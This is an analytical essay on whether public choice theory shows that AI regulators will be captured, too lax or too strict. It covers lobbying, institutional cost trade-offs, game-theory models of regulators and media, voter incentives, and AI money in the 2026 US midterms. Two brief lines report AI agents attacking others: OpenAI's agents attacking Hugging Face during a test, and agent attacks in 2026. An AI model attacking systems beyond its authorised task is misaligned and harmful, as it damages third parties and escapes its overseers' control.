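Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries less about lobbying by AI companies than about lobbying by the people whose work they threaten. He thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, a claim that fits poorly with Yandle's theory. But AI may take work from teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, whose professions are among the most powerful lobbies in America. A central AI regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. Lawyers, for instance, could press it to require that a licensed lawyer check every piece of legal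 advice from a chatbot, and customers would then pay for the lawyer whether or not they needed one.

Ball also points out that a government regulator is a monopoly. Someone unhappy with a phone company can switch to another, but a developer or citizen unhappy with a regulator usually can't. Most people distrust monopolies in other fields, and he thinks they should at least ask why regulation is an exception. He would let private bodies compete to certify developers under government supervision.

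Not all of his doubts assume that officials are selfish. The US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips had support from both parties, he writes, but Congress gave it too little money and left it with outdated computers. An AI regulator could fail in the same way even if everyone involved meant well.

Ball's worry about the professions applies mainly to a regulator with wide powers over AI products. A lawyers' association would gain little from lobbying an office that only checked whether models could help people build biological weapons. Ball would leave conflicts between consumers and the professions to legislatures, but Olson's theory implies that small groups have an advantage there too. Ball admits that such lobbying is a risk for almost any regulation of any technology.

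*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a race between policymakers and the AI industry. Policymakers can't write good rules until they have seen what AI does, and they learn much of this only as people use it. But that use also makes the industry richer, and it can turn its wealth into political power. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, they may be too weak to pass them. Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of votes it can influence, public sympathy, money, and whether its supporters live in places that decide elections. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor in the 2024 US elections.

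Early companies can also use their political power against later ones. If they persuade the government to adopt technical standards that fit their own approach, newcomers have to copy that approach, and a safer or better one may never be tried.

Callander concludes that governments should act before the industry grows too strong. He suggests an independent AI agency with some protection from political pressure, or rules that stop any one company from combining great wealth with many jobs and broad public sympathy. Ball shares his fear of lobbying but is led away from a dedicated regulator, because he worries more about what lobbies would do with a powerful agency than about delay, which Callander considers the greater danger. Callander's argument also depends on a policymaker who mostly wants to serve the public, an assumption Buchanan would question. Callander doesn't estimate how fast government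 or industry is moving, so we can't tell from his chapter how much time is left.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) gives three arguments that even an honest government could not control AI development around the world.

- **Verification.** Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium. Much of the knowledge needed to build AI is public, anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and a data centre that trains one looks much like a data centre that forecasts the weather.
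- **Self-interest.** Koonin means the interests of countries here, not those of politicians. AI brings military and economic power, so governments will break an agreement when keeping it becomes expensive. Democracies would comply where everyone could see it, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret.
- **Benefits.** Few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons. Limits on AI could cost them better medicine and harvests, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist their complaints for long.

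Koonin's example of a model that is easy to hide has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and runs on rented computers. Frontier developers use far more computing power, in large data centres of specialised chips that are harder to hide. His argument is therefore stronger for models somewhat behind the frontier than for those at the frontier. Koonin rejects a system in which developers need approval before release, but he wants American law to make them keep detailed records of safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He would also let that body require them to reduce risks. He thus trusts the state with substantial powers over domestic developers, as long as domestic supervision isn't mistaken for control of AI worldwide.

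### Will the rules be too lax or too strict?

Stigler's theory suggests that regulators will be too lenient with the companies they regulate, but another argument from incentives suggests they will be too harsh.

Suppose an official has to approve each new model before its release. One model has a 99% chance of bringing the public $1 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected benefit is $990 million and the expected damage is $200 million, so the public would gain on average from its release. But the official has good reason to reject it, because she may lose her job if she approves it and disaster follows, while the people it would have helped will probably never find out if she rejects it. Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that this incentive is why the US Food and Drug Administration takes too long to approve good medicines.

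This problem is greatest when products cannot be sold without an official's approval. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can put a model on the market without approval, and the Commission has to step in to get it withdrawn. An official who steps in immediately attracts attention from the company and its customers, so her easiest course may be to do nothing.

Public choice theorists can explain lax rules by pointing to lobbyists and strict rules by pointing to fear of blame. If their theory would fit any outcome, then the rules a state adopts are not evidence for it. Predictions about lobbying can just as easily go either way. Ball expects the healthcare and education lobbies to press for limits on AI because it threatens their work, while Koonin expects cancer doctors and educators to oppose limits because AI helps them. Both could be right, since a doctor may want a program that reads scans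 for her but not one that replaces her.

To be testable, the public choice case has to predict which kind of error regulators will make. A reasonable version would predict lax rules when an organised industry profits from a danger spread thinly over the public, and excessive caution when officials must approve each product and would be blamed for an accident. It would also predict strict rules with industry support when established companies can afford to comply and newcomers can't. The clearest evidence against it would be a lasting rule that costs an organised industry a lot and benefits a scattered public, with no other organised group gaining.

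Brennan and Buchanan admit that economic theory's assumption of self-interest doesn't easily explain why people vote, volunteer to defend their country or pay taxes voluntarily. They also note that a defender of the theory can always explain away such behavior by changing the account of what people want. If a senator defies her donors on principle, for example, the defender can say that she values her reputation for integrity more than their money. But once we allow this for every senator, we can no longer use the theory to predict what any of them will do. We would then have to give up the prediction that lobbies usually win, but we could keep Brennan and Buchanan's advice to write laws with bad officials in mind, because it doesn't depend on most officials being bad.

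### The airlines

The best-known evidence against Stigler comes from the airline industry, which he used as an example himself. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. This was a clear case of a regulator protecting an industry at its customers' expense. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not let any new major airline into the market since its creation. Within California and Texas, where the board had no power over local flights, small airlines charged much less for similar distances.

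Then, in 1978, Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out the board's control over routes and fares and provided for the board to close. Most of the large airlines had opposed the change, though United supported it. The main group that stood to gain was passengers, the sort of large, scattered group that Olson would expect to lose. Senator Edward Kennedy had drawn attention to high fares in public hearings, and the economist Alfred Kahn had begun to loosen the rules as the board's chairman. Politicians evidently saw something to gain from helping millions of people who had not organised.

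Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, defended the theory in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), arguing that an industry loses its protection once that protection stops being profitable. The board had fixed fares but not the quality of service, so airlines competed for passengers with more frequent flights and better meals. This raised their costs until most of the extra profit from high fares was gone. By the mid-1970s, he argued, regulation was no longer worth much to the airlines, so they had little reason to defend it.

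The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why most airlines fought to keep the board if they had so little to lose. Peltzman also admitted that trucking was hard to explain. Congress opened that industry to competition in 1980, despite resistance from both the companies and their union, when truckers still made large profits from their protected routes.

The 1978 law ended the government's power to decide which airlines could fly where and at what price, but it kept the safety rules for aircraft. The case is therefore a better warning about a licensing agency that chooses which companies may build frontier AI than about a law that requires all of them to report accidents. It also suggests that voters and their representatives can correct a captured regulator, although in this case it took forty years.

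## How to compare a flawed government with flawed firms

If executives and officials are equally self-interested, neither group deserves trust by default, but one may still do much less harm than the other. A tenant may think that her landlord and the city's housing inspector are both selfish and still want the inspector to visit. The inspector might take a bribe to overlook a faulty boiler, but if he never comes, nobody except the landlord will check it.

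On this view, we have to estimate what the state and the firms would each do in practice, because showing that either is flawed doesn't settle whether the state should restrain the firms.

### Comparing real institutions

Buchanan complained that economists skipped this comparison. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz called this mistake the "nirvana" approach, because it means judging real markets against an ideal. One error he listed was assuming that people could be different, for example that they would become less selfish under new rules.

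Demsetz was mainly criticising supporters of government action, but its opponents can make the same mistake. Suppose a regulator catches only 30 of every 100 dangerous AI models before release, while companies left to themselves would hold back only 10. The regulator falls far short of a perfect one, but it still stops 20 more dangerous models than the companies would have. Whether that gain is worth having depends on the regulator's other effects, such as how many good models it delays.

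Neil Komesar, a law professor, added a reason for pessimism in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He compared markets, courts and the political process by asking who is able to take part in each. When a factory's smoke does a little harm to each of 100,000 people, they can't easily bargain with the owner, few of them would gain enough from a lawsuit to cover a lawyer's fee, and the owner will probably out-lobby them. Whatever makes one institution work badly tends to make the others work badly too, so the market's poor handling of a problem is not evidence that the state would handle it well.

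AI catastrophes are an extreme case because the possible victims include nearly everyone, most of them have no dealings with the developer, and few understand the technology. We should therefore expect markets, courts and governments all to perform worse here than they do with, say, faulty appliances, and we may have to choose the least bad option.

### Trusting selfish people

It can be reasonable to trust a selfish person. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that to trust someone on some matter is to believe, for good reason, that they have an interest in taking your interests seriously. They usually have that interest because they want the relationship to continue. A mechanic in a small town has a reason to treat his regular customers fairly, because they will go elsewhere if he cheats them. The same mechanic has much less reason to be fair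 to a tourist whose car breaks down on the way through.

On this account, trust is always about a particular matter, so it makes little sense to ask whether the government is more trustworthy than the firms without saying what each is being trusted to do. Subscribers can trust an AI developer to keep its chatbot running because it wants them to renew, but people who don't subscribe have no such influence over it. An official who would be blamed for an AI disaster has a reason to prevent one, but may have no reason to care whether AI makes poor people poorer.

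Hardin doubted that most citizens could trust their government in this sense, because they know too little about officials and their incentives. They can still give or withdraw trust according to an institution's observed record, as diners do when they choose a restaurant by its hygiene rating. This *conditional trust* requires less knowledge than Hardin's kind, but somebody has to keep the record and people have to use it.

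### Adding up the losses

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) offers a way to compare flawed institutions by sorting the harm a society suffers into two kinds. *Disorder costs* are losses caused by private actors, such as theft, fraud, accidents and monopoly prices. *Dictatorship costs* are losses caused by the state and its agents, such as seizing property or using a regulator to shut out a favoured company's competitors. Bribery can cause either kind. A factory owner who pays an inspector to ignore a dangerous machine creates a disorder cost, while officials who invent a pointless permit so that they can charge for it create a dictatorship cost.

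Djankov and colleagues then describe four ways to control business, in order of increasing state power:

- **Market discipline.** Companies behave well to protect their reputations, and the state does nothing.
- **Private litigation.** Victims sue, and a judge decides.
- **Regulation.** An agency writes rules, inspects companies and punishes those that break them.
- **State ownership.** The government runs the business itself.

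As state power grows, losses from disorder fall and losses from dictatorship rise. Plotting one against the other gives a downward curve, which Djankov and colleagues call the *institutional possibility frontier*. Each point on it shows the smallest loss from disorder that a society can achieve for a given loss from dictatorship. The best institution is the one with the smallest total loss.

The table applies this to frontier AI. The numbers are invented and serve only to show how the method works.

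| Way of controlling frontier developers | Disorder cost | Dictatorship cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Private litigation | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Regulation | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| State ownership | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Regulation has the lowest total, 8, although it involves four times as much dictatorship as the market. Moving from litigation to regulation is worthwhile because it prevents 3 units of disorder and adds 2 of dictatorship. State ownership would prevent only 1 more unit of disorder than regulation and add 5 of dictatorship.

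Now suppose the developers capture the regulator. It overlooks some of their dangerous models, so the disorder cost rises from 4 to 6. It also writes rules that keep out new companies, so the dictatorship cost rises from 4 to 5. Regulation then totals 11, no better than market discipline, and litigation has the lowest total at 9. A public choice economist and a safety campaigner could both accept this method and reach opposite conclusions, because they would put different numbers in the table. Much of their disagreement is about facts, such as how often industries capture their regulators.

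Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest when one side is much more powerful than the other. Their example is the United States after the Civil War. Courts had handled most commercial disputes, but railways and other large firms could hire better lawyers than the people they injured, and some of the firms bribed judges. Between 1887 and 1917, reformers handed much of this work to regulatory agencies. They use their framework to interpret this history and don't test it against rival explanations, but the situation with AI is clearly similar, since someone harmed by a trillion-dollar company would have a hard time in court.

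Some options fall between these four. A government can write a rule and leave victims to enforce it by suing. An investor who has lost money can more easily prove that a company failed to publish a legally required figure than that it was negligent, and a judge applying a precise rule is harder to sway. For AI, a law could tell developers which safety tests to publish and let people sue if the results were missing or false. This would give officials less power than a licensing agency would, but victims would still have to find out that something was wrong.

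The same law can have different results in different countries. Djankov and colleagues think Sweden could adopt almost any policy, from near-total laissez-faire to a degree of socialism, and still get decent results, while Albania could strike a perfect balance and still have insecure property rights. They call the difference *civic capital*, the ability of a society's members to cooperate. An AI licensing agency might therefore be a good idea in one country but serve mainly to benefit the president's friends in another.

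Some rules are bad wherever they apply. Djankov and colleagues note in the published version of the paper that price controls can increase both kinds of cost, because officials play favourites when setting prices and customers have to queue and pay bribes. An AI rule could fail in the same way if it burdened careful developers with paperwork and did nothing to stop reckless ones.

### Why catastrophes don't fit the table

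The table treats all losses as interchangeable. This is reasonable for losses that a society can survive and often correct, such as overcharged customers and unfair permits, but it works badly for a disaster that ends the society.

Suppose one policy causes a certain loss of 8 units every year. Another usually causes no loss, but each year it has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 800 units. Both have an expected loss of 8 units a year, so they are equally good by that measure. After a century under the first policy, people have suffered a hundred small losses and recovered from each. Under the second, there is a 63% chance that the catastrophe has happened, and if it killed everyone, recovery is impossible.

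The sum is also too sensitive to probabilities that nobody knows. If we count human extinction as a loss of 10 million units, changing its probability by one in 10 million changes the expected loss by 1 unit, which is regulation's entire lead over litigation in the table. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, so the choice of probability determines which option comes out ahead.

It is better to compare the irreversible risks from governments and firms first, and only then add up the ordinary losses. Since people can repeal a bad law, we could accept more harm from government to reduce the risk of extinction. Congress did get rid of the Civil Aeronautics Board, though it took forty years. But states can do irreversible harm too. A government that controlled the most powerful AI might use it to watch and police its citizens so effectively that they could never remove that government.

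Adding up the losses also hides who bears them. A loss of 4 units spread over a whole country and a loss of 4 units that falls on one poor town look the same in the table, so we can't use it to judge whether an arrangement is fair.

### A regulator with its own interests

The race game between two firms assumed that the state would collect its fines. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives the regulator a choice as well. The final version appeared in *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, in a volume dated January 2026.

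Their game has three kinds of player, with many of each. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI product, a developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. Players tend to copy others of their kind who are doing better, rather than calculate the best move, so successful behaviour spreads. This method is called *evolutionary game theory*.

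In the runs described here, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.5 to make the product safe. If a regulator catches it breaking the rules, it loses 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding when a user adopts AI, for instance from a tax on sales. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing an offender costs another 0.5. When the user adopts the product, the regulator gets these amounts:

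| | Developer follows the rules | Developer breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator enforces** | 3.5 | 3 |
| **Regulator doesn't enforce** | 4 | 4 |

The regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the developer does. If the user refuses the product, enforcement still costs 0.5 and brings in nothing. In general, enforcing always leaves the regulator worse off, by the cost of enforcement plus *x*(1 − *y*) times the cost of punishing, where *x* is the share of users who trust and *y* is the share of developers who follow the rules.

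The developer's penalty doesn't appear in this formula, so even if Parliament raised it from 1.5 to 1,500, the regulator would still have no reason to impose it. Enforcement therefore disappears, and developers stop paying for safety. Users all adopt the unsafe product if it still benefits them on balance, and all refuse it if it does them more harm than good.

Alalawi and colleagues test two remedies. One is to pay the regulator a bonus for each offender it catches. If the bonus exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and all users trust AI, enforcement is worthwhile for the regulator only while more than a third of developers are breaking the rules. Once fewer do, the regulator stops enforcing, and developers soon start breaking the rules again. In some runs, this produces an endless cycle of crackdowns and neglect. A town that paid its traffic police entirely by the ticket might have the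 same problem, because officers would have little reason to patrol when most people drove safely.

The other remedy is conditional trust. Users can see the regulator's record, and those willing to adopt AI do so only if the record is good. Under this remedy, a regulator that doesn't enforce the rules gets nothing. If all developers follow the rules, a regulator that enforces them gets 4*x* minus the cost of enforcement, where *x* is the share of users who trust conditionally.

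- If enforcement costs 0.5, it pays when 4*x* is greater than 0.5, so *x* must be above 0.125, or one user in eight.
- If enforcement costs 5, *x* would have to be above 1.25. No share can be greater than 1, so enforcement never pays, even if every user watches the regulator closely.

If one user in eight trusts developers enough to adopt their products, regulators have enough reason to enforce the rules, but developers don't have enough reason to follow them. Even if every regulator enforces the rules, a developer saves 0.5 by neglecting safety and loses 1.5 only when a user adopts its product. It therefore follows the rules only if more than a third of users are trusting enough to adopt.

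Conditional trust is a simple example of Hardin's idea. The regulator is still selfish, but it now has an interest in protecting users. Conditional trust also avoids part of the problem of rational ignorance, because a user who checks whether a product is safe gets the whole benefit of her decision, while a voter who studies AI policy almost never changes the result of an election. The user still has to be able to find out whether the product is safe, though, and in the model she can do so without spending any time or money.

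Waiting for a regulator with a good record can also backfire. If enforcement is expensive and unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, users may wait forever and lose the benefits of the product. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments invest in their ability to test AI models, as Britain did with its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), so that enforcement costs regulators less. This is difficult with frontier models because testing them takes expensive computing power and scarce experts whom developers also want to hire.

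### How well the game fits frontier AI

The result depends heavily on how the regulator is funded. In the game, the regulator earns nothing unless people adopt AI, so users can punish it by staying away. Real regulators are seldom funded this way. The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute are publicly funded, and their staff would still be paid if people stopped using chatbots. A government might worry about lost growth and press the regulator to win back public confidence, but this link is much weaker than the one in the game. The regulator might also find it cheaper to improve its image than its inspections.

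A country also doesn't usually have many competing AI regulators that copy the most successful one. The game fits private auditors better, and Alalawi and colleagues say regulators may be self-interested when governments delegate enforcement to such firms. An auditor could lose business if users stopped trusting the products it had approved. The competing private certifiers that Ball proposes would be closer to the game than the Commission is.

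Another weakness, which Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model doesn't fully capture the competition between AI companies. Safety always costs a developer 0.5, however fast its rivals are moving. If a safe developer also lost its lead, and the lead was worth 2, safety would cost 2.5. A penalty of 1.5 would then deter no one, even with perfect enforcement and universal trust. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5, unless the rules slowed rivals equally and preserved the lead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as an open question when users' trust speeds up a risky race and when it slows one down.

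In Alalawi and colleagues' game, companies can't move abroad, and countries can't compete to attract them. They list both for later work. If companies could leave, a regulator that enforced the rules might lose them to a more lenient country.

The most serious gap concerns people who never use the product. Someone who refuses to use an unsafe chatbot protects herself from its bad advice, but not from a pandemic that it helps someone else start. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have adopted or refused the model. Conditional trust may therefore make products safer for their buyers but do little about catastrophic risk. Bystanders can punish a bad regulator only through politics, so the problems of voter ignorance and lobbying power return.

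### Adding the media

Users can't trust conditionally unless someone tells them how developers and regulators behave. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds to the game journalists and other commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators.

If the commentators always report accurately on developers, users adopt only safe products, so developers have to make their products safe to sell them and enforcement is unnecessary. If the commentators report accurately on regulators instead, the results resemble those of conditional trust. Users, developers and regulators all cooperate under a wide range of conditions, but not when enforcement is very expensive and unsafe AI is still somewhat useful.

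But investigations cost money, and commentators have interests too. In this model, one who doesn't investigate has to guess. Investigating pays if

*share of users who follow the media × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + damage from being wrong) > cost of investigating.*

Suppose a media outlet that guesses is wrong half the time, and the reward for an accurate report and the damage from a false one are both 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, it is worthwhile only when more than half of all users follow the media. If the cost and the reward both rise to 5, it is never worthwhile. When Balabanova and colleagues made both the reward and the damage small, accurate reporting collapsed. So the media can give regulators a reason to do their job, but only if users give the media a reason to report accurately.

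*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can pay for a reliable media source, follow a free one that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or ignore the media and either always or never adopt AI products. The reliable source often leads developers to build safe products for a while, but users then notice that nearly every product is safe and stop paying for information. Careless developers take advantage of them until the reliable source becomes worth paying for again.

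Safety and adoption don't always recover. In one set of calculations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixtures of behaviour. In 38.6% of them, developers ended up making only unsafe products and users adopted none. The population could escape from this state in simulations where players occasionally tried something new at random. High safety costs were harder to overcome. When a developer earned 0.4 from each adoption, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the product's own users. They think that ensuring safety in all circumstances also requires enforcement, mainly by governments.

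Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the roles in Alalawi's game. In single-round games with conditional trust, the GPT-4o players moved towards trust, enforcement and safe products, while the Mistral players trusted very little. Across all their experiments, Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust can make developers and regulators behave worse. But because the results depended on which language model was used, they are weak evidence of how real officials would behave.

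*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how much checking users need to do themselves, and defines trust as checking less often. For example, a user might check a product every time until it has proved safe three times in a row, then check only one time in ten. Over 100 uses, she would make about 13 checks instead of 100. The model settles into one of three states: nobody uses AI and developers make it unsafe, most people use unsafe AI, or most people use safe AI. The third state requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. If users never check, developers can shift more and more risk onto them.

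The penalty in this model is fixed in advance, which assumes that someone will reliably impose it. But in the version of Alalawi's game without conditional trust or bonuses, the regulator would never impose a penalty.

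## Whether voters and politicians face the same incentives as firms

People who aren't customers of a reckless AI developer can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but they can vote. This is the main reason to expect a selfish politician to treat them better than a selfish executive would. The voters who decide whether a politician keeps his job include the people who would get hurt, whereas an executive's job depends on shareholders, who profit if she cuts corners and gets away with it.

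The table compares the incentives of four people who might make a decision about frontier AI.

| | Who gains from the decision | Who pays for a mistake | How soon a reckoning comes | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive of an AI developer | Shareholders, staff, customers | Shareholders, up to the value of the company; bystanders beyond that | Months, as rivals release new models | The board or shareholders, unless a founder controls the votes |
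| Voter | Everyone the policy helps; the voter's own share is tiny | Everyone the policy harms | Never | Nobody |
| Politician | Supporters, donors and perhaps the public | The public; the politician only if voters notice | Two to six years in the US Congress | Voters, at an election or, in some places, by recall |
| Official | The public or a favoured industry | The public; the official only if someone blames her | Any time in a career that may outlast several governments | Superiors, within civil service rules; courts can overturn her decisions but not usually sack her |

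In November 2025, city commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, approved a data centre for Meta. A year later, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, voters removed three of them, including the mayor, but they had no power to remove Meta's chief executive.

But voters have less reason than executives to get the facts right. An executive who wrongly believes that a model is safe may lose her company. A voter who makes the same mistake could rarely have avoided harm by voting differently, because one vote almost never decides an election. Elections give politicians a reason to please the public, but how much good this does depends on what the public asks for.

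### What people vote for

Geoffrey Brennan, Buchanan's co-author on *The Reason of Rules*, and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people vote much as fans cheer at a football match. A fan shouts because she enjoys taking her team's side, not because she thinks her shouting will decide the game. Brennan and Lomasky called this kind of voting *expressive voting*.

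Suppose one candidate's AI policy would make a voter $1,000 better off, but she would get $5 worth of satisfaction from voting for his opponent, who insults billionaires. If her vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, voting for the first candidate raises her expected gain from the policy by less than a hundredth of a cent, so she votes for the opponent. With the same motives, she would take the $1,000 if the choice were hers alone, as it is when she picks a phone contract, because her choice would determine whether she got it.

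Expressive voting can make people more generous as well as angrier. Someone who wouldn't pay extra for a chatbot from a careful developer may still vote for a law that requires all developers to be careful and makes every chatbot more expensive, because her vote costs her almost nothing and lets her support something she believes in.

Bryan Caplan is less optimistic. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that people enjoy holding some beliefs more than others, and indulge in the enjoyable ones when being wrong does them little harm. He calls this *rational irrationality*. A rationally ignorant voter doesn't bother to learn and might admit it, but the voter Caplan describes is confident and wrong. For example, a man may vote in the belief that foreigners are ruining the economy, but check the figures carefully before refusing to sell to them.

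Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions about the economy to about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists. The public was much more worried about imports, immigration and job losses from technology, and the gap remained after he adjusted for factors such as income and job security. His argument depends on the economists being mostly right. Experts disagree so much about the dangers of frontier AI that we often can't tell which voters are irrational.

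Both theories fit the finding that self-interest is a poor guide to political opinions. In *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (1980), Sears, Lau and colleagues used a 1976 survey of Americans and found that people without health insurance were hardly more likely than others to want national health insurance, and the unemployed were hardly more likely to want the government to guarantee jobs. Ideology and party loyalty predicted opinions much better.

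Self-interest does affect voters' views when the stakes are large and obvious. Smokers, for example, oppose cigarette taxes much more than non-smokers do. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014) that self-interest looks weak mainly because researchers define it too narrowly, as money in the short term. Still, step 3 of the dispute, that voters are self-interested too, at best partly describes how they vote, and carelessness may be a bigger problem than selfishness.

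### Voting for other people's benefit

*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) shows that a voter who cares even a little about strangers can have good reason to vote, however large the election is. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion to its size, but the number of people who benefit from the right result rises, so the two effects cancel out.

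Suppose the better candidate's policies are worth $100 to each resident, half the residents vote, and each voter's chance of deciding the election is 2 divided by the number of voters. Suppose also that an unselfish voter values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of her own.

| | Town | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 300 million |
| Voters | 5,000 | 150 million |
| Chance of casting the deciding vote | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 75 million |
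| Value of voting to a selfish voter | 4 cents | About a ten-thousandth of a cent |
| Value of voting to an unselfish voter | About $40 | About $40 |

In the country, the unselfish voter values the benefit to strangers at 0.1 × 300 million × $100 = $3 billion, so a 1 in 75 million chance of causing it is worth $40. The selfish voter should stay home in both places.

Edlin and colleagues conclude that people who vote for rational reasons will mostly choose the candidate they consider best for the country, because their own share of the benefit is too small to matter. People can therefore be quite selfish when they shop and still vote for the public good, which is almost the opposite of what step 3 suggests.

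The $40 figure applies only if the voter picks the better candidate. If she has a probability *q* of doing so, her vote is worth $40 × (2*q* − 1), since a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good. Her vote is worth $8 if *q* is 60% and nothing if it is 50%. At 40%, her vote does $8 of harm, even if she means well.

An electorate can choose better than its average member if voters' mistakes are random. Suppose 10 voters in 100 know which candidate has the better AI policy and the other 90 guess. About 45 of the guessers get it right, so the better candidate wins with about 55 votes. But if a shared error leads 54 of the 90 to choose wrongly, the better candidate gets 36 + 10 = 46 votes and loses. Caplan thinks such errors are common. They seem especially likely with AI, which many people know mainly from films, adverts and chatbots.

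### Prevention wins few votes

Most frontier safety rules are meant to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet, and voters may not reward this even when it works. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared county results in American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. It separated spending on relief, which helps people after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, which is done beforehand to reduce the damage.

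The president's party gained votes in counties that received more disaster relief, but it gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. By that estimate, a president who spent $100 million on preparedness would prevent about $1.5 billion in damage without a detectable gain in votes at the next election. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million a year on preparedness.

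Voters may not be as short-sighted as this suggests. Relief often comes as a cheque, while preparedness comes as a stronger bridge or a better drainage plan, so voters may simply be rewarding cash. Preparedness budgets were also so small that a modest reward from voters would have been hard to detect. Neither point is very reassuring about AI policy, because a law that stops a model from helping terrorists doesn't give voters money, and they won't know which attack it prevented.

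This weakens the politician's advantage over the executive. Both will tend to neglect a danger that might arise after they leave their jobs, and the executive at least loses money if her own model causes an early disaster. We should expect governments to act mostly after accidents, when voters are watching. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 may have helped by alarming people without doing much damage.

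### Money in the 2026 midterms

Even voters who know what they want may lose to a well-funded lobby, as Olson and Callander would expect. The November 2026 US midterm elections were the first big test of this for AI.

Most of the specialised money came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic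 barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

Estimates of the total vary with what people count.

- A tracker that Stan cites puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.
- Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, gives $72.3 million, from federal records as of 6 November.
- NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by the group's own count, more than $63 million for Public First.
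- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what donors gave instead of what committees spent, and arrives at more than $180 million for super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors.

Adding up political committees' spending can easily count the same dollar twice, because committees give money to each other. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that by mid-October Leading the Future's main committee had raised about $76 million and paid out $52 million, $47 million of which went to other committees. November's totals were also provisional, because committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports.

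The same donors gave far more through other channels. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Each gave another $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, according to a December filing cited in UA.News' *Суперкомитет президента Трампа потратил $471 млн на выборы в США*. Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer but has many other political interests, spent more than $445 million.

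### What the money bought

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But a committee can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes this as a deliberate strategy to earn the winners' loyalty and improve the committee's record.

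Close races are a better test, and the network's candidates lost all three competitive general elections in which it backed someone, according to Gage. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where press accounts say two linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

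The country swung heavily to the Democrats, who ended up with 260 seats in the House and took nine Senate seats from the Republicans. Most of the losing candidates with industry support were Republicans, and many would have lost without that support, so their defeats don't show that voters had rejected AI money.

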